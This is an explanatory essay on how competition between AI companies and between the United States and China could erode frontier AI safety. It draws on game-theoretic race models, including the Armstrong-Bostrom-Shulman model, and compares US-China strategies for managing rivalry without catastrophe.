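# How nations can compete over advanced technology without a race to the bottom on safety and security

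## What is a race to the bottom on safety, and who is racing?

In a race to the bottom on safety, each competitor lowers its safety standards because the others do or might, until all are worse off than if they had all kept their standards. The worry now centres on frontier AI, the most capable AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these systems.

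The heads of two of these companies discussed the problem at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AI with the full range of human abilities in five to ten years. He said a slightly slower pace might be good, so that society could get the change right, but this "would require some coordination". Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought it might take only one or two years, but said he preferred Hassabis's timeline. When the moderator told him he could just slow down, Amodei replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an "enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down" was very hard to get. In another Davos panel, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*, Hassabis said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate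 a pause if every company and country joined.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from these remarks to build an economic model of firms that compete under a threat of disaster. The paper and Transformer both attribute to Amodei the statement that a slowdown "would be better for the world", but the World Economic Forum's machine-made transcript and the one in the newsletter A Letter a Day attribute it to Hassabis. The difference matters little, since Amodei did say that he wished he had five to ten years. An executive gives up nothing by favouring a joint slowdown that nobody is organising, so the exchange is weak evidence of what either man would do if a rival stopped, though it is good evidence of how two well-placed people describe their situation.

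### Standards, safety and security

In 1974 the law professor William Cary argued that Delaware and other US states were loosening their company law to attract firms, which pay fees and taxes to the state that charters them. He called this a race for the bottom. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in firms chartered under lax law, so the same competition could push standards up.

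The same disagreement exists in the debate over AI, and the definition doesn't settle it. In a race to the bottom, competition causes standards to fall and everyone ends up worse off. A company that skips a test because it thinks the test is useless doesn't meet this definition, since it would skip the test even without rivals. The term also doesn't fit a contest in which one side lowers its standards, wins and is glad it did.

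Safety here means preventing harm from a technology that behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Security means protecting the technology from theft, sabotage and misuse. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) makes a similar distinction between safe systems, which reliably work as intended, and secure systems, which have limited potential for misuse or subversion. Competition can affect safety and security differently. A company with a lead has a selfish reason to stop rivals from stealing its model, so it may spend more on guarding the model while shortening its safety tests.

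### The race between firms and the race between states

Companies compete for customers, investors and staff. In most industries that gives them some reason to be careful, because buyers avoid dangerous products, courts award damages and regulators step in. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argue that these incentives are probably weaker in AI. Buyers can hardly judge how safe a complex model is, and some of the harm falls on people who never bought it, just as faulty brakes endanger pedestrians as well as drivers. Careful development also takes time and money, and the delay hurts a company most in markets where being first is most valuable.

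States compete for military and economic power, and no court or regulator has authority over them. One law could bind every American developer, but binding both American and Chinese developers requires an agreement between governments that distrust each other.

The race between companies and the race between countries speed each other up. A foreign rival gives companies at home a reason not to slow down and their government a reason not to make them, which was Amodei's answer on stage. In turn, companies trying to beat a domestic competitor advance their country's technology, and a rival government has to respond to that advance whatever the companies' motive. Research also crosses borders through publication, hiring, imitation and theft, so a step one firm takes to get ahead at home can help a firm abroad.

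Amodei thinks the link can be cut. He said at Davos that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the contest would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that the two of them could work it out. That is optimistic even if export controls work as well as he hopes. OpenAI, xAI and Meta also build large models, and he did not say how the companies would settle on a pace. Chinese developers also face their own commercial pressures. Z.ai, for example, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion, which had grown to $65 billion by mid-July, according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

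### Two games

Whether careful competitors can stay careful depends on what each would gain by cheating. Two standard games illustrate the difference. In each, two players choose to be careful or careless. The numbers are only illustrative, and higher is better.

| Choices | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 3 each | 4 each |
| One careless, one careful | 4 for the careless, 1 for the careful | 3 for the careless, 1 for the careful |
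| Both careless | 2 each | 2 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses to be careful or careless. If the rival is careful, a careless player scores 4 and a careful one scores 3. If the rival is careless, a careless player scores 2 and a careful one scores 1. Carelessness is better by one point either way, so both players choose it and score 2, although both could have scored 3. Being sure of the rival's good intentions does not help, because a player still gains by exploiting a careful rival. Mutual carelessness is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices in which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone.

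In the assurance game, a player facing a careful rival does better to be careful too, scoring 4 instead of 3. A player facing a careless rival does better to be careless, scoring 2 instead of 1. The game therefore has two equilibria, a good one where both players are careful and a bad one where both are careless, and the one they reach depends on what they expect of each other. If a player thinks the rival will be careful with probability *p*, being careful is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* on average, and being careless is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. The player does better to be careful when *p* is above one half.

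The difference is how a player fares when it is careless and the others are careful. If the prize for winning outweighs the added danger, that player does better than it would if everyone were careful. It does worse if the danger is a shared hazard, meaning a disaster that would hit every competitor no matter who caused it, and is large enough to spoil the victory.

The two games call for different remedies. Players in a prisoner's dilemma need someone to change the payoffs. With these numbers, a penalty of more than one point on carelessness makes care the better choice whatever the rival does. Liability law or a regulator can impose that penalty on companies, but states would have to impose it on each other. Repeated dealings can also discourage carelessness to some extent. Players in an assurance game need only good reason to believe that the other side is being careful, which inspections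 or visible pauses can provide.

How much reassurance they need depends on the stakes. If the lone careful player gets −5 instead of 1, perhaps because falling behind means domination by an enemy, then care is worth choosing only when *p* is above seven eighths. Even a fairly trusting state could race then. Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely, four of which change a payoff in the table. Large shared gains raise the payoff to mutual care, and large shared losses lower the payoff to mutual carelessness. Low exposure reduces the harm to a player who is careful when the other is not, and a low advantage from cheating reduces what the careless player gains. The fifth, high trust, raises *p*.

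Mistaking either game for the other does harm. In a prisoner's dilemma, promises without penalties leave the honest party with a payoff of 1. Threats and secrecy in an assurance game can destroy the trust that would have been enough to sustain cooperation, leaving both sides with a payoff of 2.

Transformer calls the executives' situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which a firm keeps developing whatever its rival does. Fudenberg and Koh's model produces that pattern when the risk is low relative to the profits. Once the risk is high, a firm in the model prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. The Davos remarks fit either game, since players in both prefer mutual care to mutual carelessness. The games differ in whether a company would keep developing after its rival had visibly stopped, and neither man said what his company would do.

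### How far apart the United States and China are

In January 2026 Hassabis said China was only months behind the United States, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI's Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026), and later measurements roughly agree. The broadest is from the research organisation Epoch AI, which in May 2026 compared open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones on an index that combines many benchmarks. From January to late May the best open models trailed by an average of four months if coming within statistical error of an older closed model's score counted as matching it, and by six if they had to equal the score outright. The index compares open and closed models, not countries, although the leading open models in Epoch's data are Chinese. Epoch adds that its estimate may understate the gap, because open models tend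 to do worse on private tests and leading closed developers do not always release their best systems. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, found two Chinese models four to seven months behind on hacking skills, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. AISI warns that this result, which covers only cyber tasks, does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two American models made in April 2026. The Decoder reported on a later joint British and American test of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 beat Z.ai's GLM-5.2, one of the two models in AISI's study, but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks. CAISI, which belongs to one of the two competing governments, judged the overall abilities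 of GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, similar to those of an OpenAI model from the previous December. None of these figures measures how long China would need to catch up if American developers stopped, since followers learn partly by copying the leader.

The gap in chips is harder to measure. One rough proxy is the computation used to train particular models. Epoch estimates about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model released in January 2026, and eleven times as many, 6.6 × 10²⁵, for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, though it marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative. The ratio depends heavily on which models are compared, falling to about four if Alibaba's Qwen3-Max replaces Kimi K2.5 and rising to more than eighty if xAI's Grok 4 replaces GPT-5, again using speculative estimates. Training computation also doesn't show how many chips a country has, or how many of them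 are running experiments or serving users. It is a poor guide to ability on its own, since Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index and GPT-5 scored 150, a difference well within the margin of error.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Arguments about AI rivalry often run together three claims: that a race exists, that racing lowers safety, and that whoever slows down loses.

Competitors are in a race if they hurry in order to be ahead of each other. A lag of a few months between developers in two countries cannot show that they are racing, because each could be building for its own customers and care little who comes first. The evidence has to come from what companies and governments say and do. Askell and colleagues point out that much of the discussion assumes a finishing line, whereas AI may turn out to be a contest to stay ahead that nobody finally wins, so the pressure would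 not end.

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, write that race dynamics create pressure to deploy systems before adequate safety testing. This causal claim is common and plausible, but they don't measure the effect in their overview of risks. A test would have to compare how careful developers are under more and less competition. The effect could vary by customer, since a hospital or a bank may well choose the more reliable product, and by type of harm, since customers don't pay extra to protect strangers from a disaster.

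The claim that whoever slows down loses is the least certain of the three for companies. Askell and colleagues note that the second firm into a market can use the pioneer's research, knows more about what buyers want and faces clearer rules, and that some scholars think these advantages often outweigh those of being first. If that were true in AI, companies would gain less from speed and a race to the bottom would be less likely. Their own analysis assumes at least a moderate advantage for the first mover, which they present as the pessimistic case. Amodei argued at Davos that American companies could settle the matter among themselves but that the United States could not safely slow down alone. He may be right about one and wrong about the other. Even a false belief that slowing down means losing would do much of the same damage, because a government or company that holds it will cut the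 same corners whether or not it has good grounds.

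## What does "competition without catastrophe" mean as a strategy?

A government's willingness to take risks to avoid losing depends on what it thinks it would lose. Since Donald Trump's first term, American officials have described their policy towards China as "strategic competition", a phrase that leaves unclear what the two countries are competing for and what winning would look like. In *Competition Without Catastrophe*, published in Foreign Affairs, Campbell and Sullivan (2019) made this criticism and tried to answer both questions. Kurt Campbell had run Asia policy at the State Department under Barack Obama, and Jake Sullivan had been national security adviser to Joe Biden, then vice-president. Both returned to government when Biden became president in 2021, and for four years they could act on much of what they had written.

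### Coexistence without an end point

For about four decades the United States had followed a policy of engagement, building diplomatic and economic ties with China. Campbell and Sullivan thought its basic mistake was to assume that these ties could fundamentally change China's political system, economy and foreign policy. They thought the new advocates of a hard line were making much the same mistake by assuming that pressure would make China give in or even collapse.

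American containment of the Soviet Union rested on the diplomat George Kennan's prediction that the Soviet system would decay from within. *Competition Without Catastrophe* offers no similar prediction about China because it sees no basis for one. The Communist Party has adapted many times, often brutally, and its use of AI in mass surveillance makes it harder for opponents to organise. If the Chinese state did collapse, according to the essay, the cause would probably be internal rather than American pressure. China is also a far stronger economic competitor. No other American adversary of the past century reached 60 per cent of US economic output, and China passed that mark in 2014. By 2019 it was the top trading partner of more than two thirds of the world's countries. The Strategist's *China and America are not destined for war* adds that the United States and the Soviet Union had almost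 no economic ties to lose.

They also reject a "grand bargain" in which the United States would concede a sphere of influence in Asia in return for Chinese promises. They argue that the deal would harm allies and that nobody could enforce it, since a rising China would probably break it once its power and preferences had changed. Any agreement to hold back a technology whose value is growing is hard to enforce for the same reason.

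"Competition Without Catastrophe" proposes "clear-eyed coexistence", a steady state that the United States and China can both live with indefinitely. Competition becomes "a condition to be managed rather than a problem to be solved". The United States should still seek favourable terms, which the essay sets out in four domains.

"Competition Without Catastrophe" advises the United States to stop trying to restore its primacy in the western Pacific and to concentrate on deterrence, buying cheaper weapons such as unmanned submarines instead of more aircraft carriers. China would have to accept that American forces and alliances will stay in the region. On Taiwan, the paper aims only for a tacit commitment by both sides not to change the status quo unilaterally. It also calls for rules at least as detailed as the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, and more channels for officers to quickly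 explain what their ships and aircraft are doing.

The economic part of the strategy is based on reciprocity. Market democracies would write common rules on matters such as state-owned companies and digital trade, and China would get full access to their markets only by meeting the same standards. In politics, the strategy calls on American officials to promote democratic values for their own sake and stop treating other countries as battlegrounds in a contest with China. They should also routinely criticise Chinese human rights abuses, even if China threatens that this will unsettle relations.

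Global governance covers problems that neither country can solve alone, including climate change, pandemics, economic crises and the spread of nuclear weapons. "Competition Without Catastrophe" advises the United States to compete first and offer cooperation second. It argues that if American officials seem too eager for help on a shared problem, Chinese officials will demand concessions on American interests in return, and that the United States should refuse to make them.

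### Technology, and which catastrophe they feared

"Competition Without Catastrophe" treats technology mainly as an area in which the United States should be ahead. It calls for much more public money for basic research, AI, biotechnology and computing power, and for an immigration policy that attracts skilled people. It accepts some new limits on technology trade and investment, but only for technologies critical to national security or human rights, and only after consulting industry and allied governments. It warns that wider limits could cut the United States off from foreign talent and ideas and push other countries towards China. It cites the Trump administration's campaign against the Chinese company Huawei, which pressed other countries to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks without first coordinating with them or offering an affordable alternative.

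Campbell and Sullivan never define the catastrophe in their title, but the dangers they describe are nearly all military. They worry about an escalatory spiral, a misunderstanding over Taiwan or the South China Sea that sets off a larger war, and crises that could escalate in new domains such as space and cyberspace. The accidents they mention are collisions between ships or aircraft. Their list of shared global problems does not include AI. They come closest to discussing safety in a short passage on norms for AI, autonomous weapons and gene editing. There they foresee a struggle to define proper conduct and then "pressure laggards to get in line", which treats safety standards as another part of the competition.

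As written in 2019, the strategy is a plan for avoiding war, and it only partly applies to technological accidents. Hotlines and rules of the road help manage encounters between two armed forces. But a developer that shortens its tests because a foreign rival is close behind creates danger without any encounter, and the other government may not know about it. The essay's call for heavier investment in AI could even add to the pressure to shorten tests, a possibility the essay doesn't discuss.

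Sullivan has since widened the idea. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) argues that the two countries should not race ahead in AI without talking to each other about its grave risks. The notes to his interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, summarise his position as "managed competition", in which the two countries still "compete like hell". In *The Tech High Ground*, Sullivan (2026) also calls technology the central front in the rivalry.

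### Guardrails and fences, 2021 to 2024

The 2019 essay's ideas acquired two slogans under the Biden administration. Biden told Xi Jinping in November 2021 that the two countries needed "common-sense guardrails" to keep competition from turning into conflict. Sullivan described the technology policy as "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a few critical technologies and ordinary trade in everything else. In *Remarks by Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen at Press Conference*, Treasury Secretary Yellen (2023) described American security measures as transparent and "narrowly scoped", and stressed the importance of explaining them directly to the Chinese. *Remarks by Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen*, delivered in Beijing the following spring, listed the administration's priorities as national security, fair terms for American workers and firms, and cooperation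 "where both countries can and must", which is close to the balance the 2019 essay recommended.

The "small yard" of restricted technologies was hard to keep small. In September 2022 Sullivan said that staying a couple of generations ahead of competitors in certain technologies, including advanced chips, was no longer enough, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". New restrictions on chip sales to China followed within weeks. A government can pursue the largest possible lead in a few technologies and still call its policy narrow, but that is little comfort to China if AI depends on those technologies.

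The guardrails also proved hard to maintain. After Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled several military talks and suspended talks on climate change. The two presidents didn't agree to restore the military contacts until November 2023. Campbell and Sullivan had told American officials to refuse this kind of linkage, but their advice left a gap, because refusing to bargain over shared problems doesn't make the other side keep talking. This matters for AI safety because a channel for warnings about dangerous systems is most useful in a crisis, when a government is also most likely to close it.

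The two countries avoided war in these years, but the strategy can't be given much credit for that, because they had also avoided war during the decades of engagement. A clearer sign of progress is that Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement brought AI into a framework that Campbell and Sullivan had designed for ships and aircraft.

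### Rudd and RAND

Kevin Rudd, a former prime minister of Australia, developed a similar idea called "managed strategic competition", first in the 2021 essay *Short of War* and then in his 2022 book *The Avoidable War*. He proposes that the US and Chinese governments privately agree on hard limits around the issues most likely to start a war, above all Taiwan. Within those limits, they would compete as hard as they liked over trade, technology, military strength and ideas. They would also cooperate where their interests coincide, for example by agreeing on acceptable military uses of AI.

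Rudd puts less weight than Campbell and Sullivan on securing terms that favour the United States, which may make his version easier for Chinese leaders to accept. It depends more on limits, so each government has to tell its rival where its red lines are, and the rival has to be able to see whether anyone has crossed one. Governments can spot warships near an island by satellite, but they have no equally good way to check how carefully a laboratory tests its models.

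In *Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry*, Mazarr, Kerrigan and Lenain (2025) look for limited arrangements that might hold for five to seven years. This is a more modest goal than a full programme for coexistence, which they don't consider plausible yet. They accept that the rivalry comes from conflicting interests and deep mistrust, not from misunderstanding. They draw on work by pairs of American and Chinese scholars on Taiwan, the South China Sea and competition in science and technology, and on a review of other scholars' analyses of Chinese-language documents.

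Some of their recommendations go further than anything in the 2019 essay. American officials would openly reject absolute victory and accept the legitimacy of the Chinese Communist Party. Both countries would seek agreements to limit cyber competition, and give up technologies and military doctrines that put the other's nuclear deterrent at risk. They would also jointly manage the worst dangers of new technologies and step back from "the most extreme versions" of efforts to undermine each other's progress in science and technology. The recommendations combine these steps with deterrence, and present firmness and stability as two sides of one approach. Their method can show that informed people on both sides consider such steps possible, but not that the steps would work, and scholars who agree to an idea in a study do not commit their governments to it.

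RAND's page for *Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry* (2025) lists the report as withdrawn "for further review", without giving a reason. The Wire, an Indian news site, reported that RAND withdrew it within a couple of days of publication. Readers can still judge the arguments on their merits, but the report is not a reliable source for RAND's settled view or for official thinking. Before the withdrawal was widely discussed, some commentators had read the report as evidence of a major shift in American thinking about China, but The Japan Times (2025) disputed that reading.

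| | Campbell and Sullivan | Rudd | Mazarr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended end state | Steady coexistence on terms that favour the United States | Continued rivalry without war, with the outcome left open | A less dangerous rivalry, through partial arrangements lasting some years |
| Fields of competition | Military position in Asia, trade, technology, political appeal, global rules | Trade, technology, military strength, ideas | Much the same, but without seeking absolute victory |
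| Off limits | Unilateral change to Taiwan's status; coercion of US allies | Red lines that the two governments agree in private | Denying the other government's legitimacy; threatening its nuclear deterrent |
| How safety is protected | Norms for new technologies, with pressure on those who lag | Possible agreement on military AI | Joint management of the worst dangers of new technologies |

The last row has the least detail in all three columns. None of the three strategies explains how a government would know whether its rival's developers were being careful, or what it should do if they were not.

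### The case for winning

In *No Substitute for Victory*, published in Foreign Affairs in 2024, Matt Pottinger and Mike Gallagher attacked the whole approach. Pottinger was a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Gallagher, a Republican, had chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. They compared Biden's policy to the détente of the 1970s, when American governments eased tensions with the Soviet Union and, in their view, gave it room to expand. They thought the Biden administration valued calm meetings so highly that it held back from confronting China. Managing a competition makes sense only if both sides want to, and they saw no sign that Xi did.

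Their alternative was to say openly that the United States means to win. Winning would mean that China's rulers give up trying to prevail over the United States and its friends, and that the Chinese people look for a less repressive form of government. Under this strategy, the United States would accept more friction with China, spend far more on defence and cut China off from much Western technology.

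Rush Doshi, who had worked on China policy in Biden's White House, replied in the same magazine that a campaign to change China's government would lose the support of allies and make the rivalry harder to contain. Jessica Chen Weiss and James Steinberg, who also replied, thought outside pressure was as likely to strengthen authoritarian rule as to weaken it. The Cold War doesn't settle the matter, because Ronald Reagan, whom Pottinger and Gallagher admire, put heavy pressure on the Soviet Union but also negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev and signed a treaty with him abolishing a class of missiles.

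The part of the dispute that matters most for safety is what each government expects to suffer if it falls behind. As in the assurance game described earlier, a government needs far more reassurance before it will hold back if it expects an enemy to dominate it should it alone be careful. If the United States announced that it was seeking the end of Communist rule, Chinese leaders would have reason to expect such domination. Pottinger and Gallagher could answer that Chinese leaders already expect it and that American restraint won't change their minds. If they are right, reassurance would achieve little, and the United States would have to rely on its lead or on penalties. But their evidence is mostly about Xi's general ambitions, and a leader who wants to dominate a rival can still fear an accident that would harm his own country.

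### Beijing's objection

Chinese officials have long objected from the other direction, because they regard any description of the relationship that starts from competition as a polite word for containment. In March 2023 Qin Gang, then foreign minister, said that no number of guardrails could prevent a derailment if the United States kept speeding down the wrong path. The objection reflects a practical worry that Campbell and Sullivan had reported four years earlier. Chinese leaders feared that better crisis communication would embolden American forces by making it less dangerous to take risks near China's coast.

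China's position has since softened a little. In May 2026 Xi proposed a relationship of "constructive strategic stability", based mainly on cooperation, with "moderate competition", according to Xinhua's *New vision charts course for China, U.S. to get along*. A commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *Steering constructive China-US relationship of strategic stability forward on steady, sustained course* (2026), accepts competition between major powers, provided they keep to boundaries and rules. Analysts quoted in CNA's *'Constructive strategic stability'* saw the proposal as an attempt to set limits on competition rather than end it, which is rather close to what the Americans had been offering.

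The words still matter because they imply different limits. In September 2026, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that the agreed relationship rested on respect, fairness and reciprocity, and that fairness included "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", as Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reported. Taken literally, this would rule out both a policy of keeping the largest possible lead in AI and a Chinese attempt to gain one. Neither government has named a policy it would give up as a result, and the White House account of the May talks did not use Xi's phrase, according to CNA.

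### The plans of July 2025 and Bessent's speech

The two governments had published their AI plans within three days of each other, on 23 and 26 July 2025. The American plan, *Winning the Race*, is much closer in spirit to Pottinger and Gallagher than to Campbell and Sullivan. It opens with Trump calling for unchallenged technological dominance. The consultancy American Global Strategies (2026) quotes with approval the plan's claim, "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". The administration also promised to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. Yet the plan includes safety work, such as research on how AI systems reach their outputs and how to control them, and government testing of frontier models for national security risks. The administration treated this as work for Americans and offered China no part in it.

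*The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) disputes the premise that AI is a race with one finish line and one winner, because the United States and China are following different paths to leadership. If that is right, the plan overstates what a country would lose by taking more time.

China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, which Premier Li Qiang presented in Shanghai, emphasises cooperation. It calls for systems to test AI for risks, information sharing about threats, joint emergency response and a leading role for the United Nations. Li also proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation. But a plan addressed to foreigners is weak evidence of how China behaves at home, and a 2017 national plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Neither of the July plans commits to slowing AI development if safety work falls behind.

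American officials have since tried to combine the two approaches. In September 2026 Scott Bessent, Trump's treasury secretary, warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). On 10 November he gave a much warmer speech in New York, a week before he was due to join Trump in Shenzhen for another meeting with Xi.

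In the speech, Bessent argued that the need to manage new risks will grow as AI advances, and that the two countries should manage them without "illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The countries would keep competing, but he expected them to use a new dialogue to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. On trade, Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) quotes him as saying that the American aim was "to de-risk, not to decouple". The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, told the same audience that both countries "stand to gain from cooperation and lose from confrontation", according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary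 Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (2026).

The outline is similar to that of the 2019 essay, with technological accidents now among the catastrophes to avoid. Exchanging test methods is also an important addition because it could help developers find a fault before release, whereas an alert channel is useful only after something has gone wrong. But Bessent was describing what he expected from talks, and nothing in the reported speech would limit how fast either country moves or require its developers to pass a test. The Straits Times notes that in September, when Trump and Xi agreed on the alert system, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent's two statements are compatible if the United States cooperates on safety only where doing so does not reduce its lead.

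## Why might rivals who fear the same accident still cut safety?

The risk of a disaster that would hit both the United States and China seems to give each government a reason to be careful, but each weighs that risk against its fear of the other's victory. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of this choice in *Racing to the Precipice*, and several later papers extend it.

### The Armstrong model

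In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

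A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. Another number, μ, measures how much capability matters compared with caution. When μ is large, the gaps in capability between teams are usually bigger than the advantage any team could gain by skipping precautions.

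Suppose that no team knows any capability, including its own. This is less strange than it sounds, because researchers may know their staff and budget without knowing how hard AI is to build. All the teams are then in the same position and choose the same *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*, so the cut gains the team ε*se*/μ. The cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous, which matters only if it wins, so the cost is ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

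*s* = μ/(*ne*),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula.

With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, both teams' safety levels settle at 0.5. If both start fully safe, at 1, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. A team that cuts its safety to 0.9 wins about 60 per cent of the time and raises its expected payoff to 0.54. Its best choice against a fully safe rival is about 0.82. The rival's best reply to 0.82 is 0.70, the best reply to 0.70 is 0.62, and the replies continue down towards 0.5. At that point each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half of what it would have been if both had stayed fully safe.

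Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. The runner-up can win only by accepting Δ less safety than the leader, so overtaking a leader with safety *s* is worth at most *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up therefore overtakes whenever *es* is greater than Δ, and the leader can keep its place only by holding its safety down to

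*s* = Δ/*e*,

or 1 if the margin is at least as large as *e*. This too matches the paper. The average margin between the top two teams is μ/(*n* + 1), so as long as μ is no larger than *e*, the average risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)).

Armstrong and colleagues also work out a case in which each team knows only its own capability. Their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | μ | *e* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
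|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 (50%) | 2/3 (67%) | 2/3 (67%) |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 4/5 (80%) | 5/6 (83%) | 5/6 (83%) |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |

Knowing a rival's position can make a race more dangerous because it shows each team exactly how much it would gain by cutting safety. For a team that knows nothing, a small cut only slightly improves its chance of winning. A runner-up that knows it is 0.1 behind can work out how much safety to cut to turn certain defeat into certain victory. The leader can work this out too, and at *e* = 1 it has to cut its own safety to 0.1 to stay ahead, which leaves a 90 per cent chance of disaster. A leader with a wide margin can be careful and still win, but in about half of two-team races with μ = 1 the margin is below 0.3.

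Secrecy between rivals can lower the risk of an accident or raise it. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. That becomes rare as μ grows, so secrecy lowers the risk from 42 to 33 per cent when μ is 2. But when enmity is low, a leader that can see its margin needs only a small one to be fully safe, while a weak team that can't see its rival still cuts safety. In the example with *e* = 0.1, secrecy raises the risk from 10 to 39 per cent.

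### How bad the accident is compared with losing

When enmity (*e*) is 1, a team that expects to lose gives up nothing by risking a disaster, since defeat and disaster are equally bad for it. Enmity falls as the accident gets worse. If winning is worth 1, losing 0 and a disaster −9, then losing leaves a team 1 worse off than winning and a disaster leaves it 10 worse off, so *e* is 0.1. Fear of the accident makes the teams safer in that case, but some danger remains unless nobody knows anything about capabilities.

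*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a bleaker model of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. In this model, the catastrophe would hit every player, so it doesn't affect any player's choice between moving and waiting. However large the catastrophe, players choose based on their fear that a rival will move first. But this reasoning holds only if the expected harm is the same whether a player moves or waits. In the Armstrong model it differs, because a careful team makes disaster less likely by winning.

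*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) allows for the harm from an uncontrolled AI to exceed the gain from winning, and argues that self-interest could then lead countries to a moratorium. In its model, governments can either pause completely or race with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The two papers differ partly over what a government can achieve by restraint. A government has a strong reason to hold back if it thinks its own choice changes the odds of an accident, but little reason if it thinks its rival will cause one anyway.

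### Luck and what states know about each other

In the Armstrong model the highest score always wins, but in real research a weaker team sometimes wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A state whose score is ahead by *g* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*mg*)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 65 per cent if *m* is 6 and 99 per cent if *m* is 50. The Armstrong model is the limiting case in which *m* is infinite.

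Risk usually rises with decisiveness, because a state won't give up safety for speed if the extra speed hardly changes its chances of winning. Decisiveness also affects whether states are safer knowing each other's capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety sharply when they learn they are close. With enmity of 0.9 and μ = 1.44, openness is safer than secrecy when decisiveness (*m*) is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. The difference can be very small, though. For the same enmity and μ, the Armstrong formulas, which assume perfect decisiveness, give a risk of about 49 per cent either way.

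They illustrate secrecy between distant rivals with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were making missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles rapidly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The authors think that credible information about the Soviet arsenal might have prevented a dangerous race. They illustrate the opposite danger with the space race. President Eisenhower did not treat the American satellite programme as urgent until October 1957, when the launch of Sputnik showed that the Soviet programme was ahead. The first American satellite followed four months later.

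The atomic bomb is an example of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb could work, and the United States began to spend heavily on it. The United States tested the first bomb in 1945, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

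These cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they can't confirm it. They are also better evidence that governments hurried than that they neglected safety, since a count of missiles doesn't measure skipped precautions. In Teller's case, the physicists checked the danger before the test and found it improbable.

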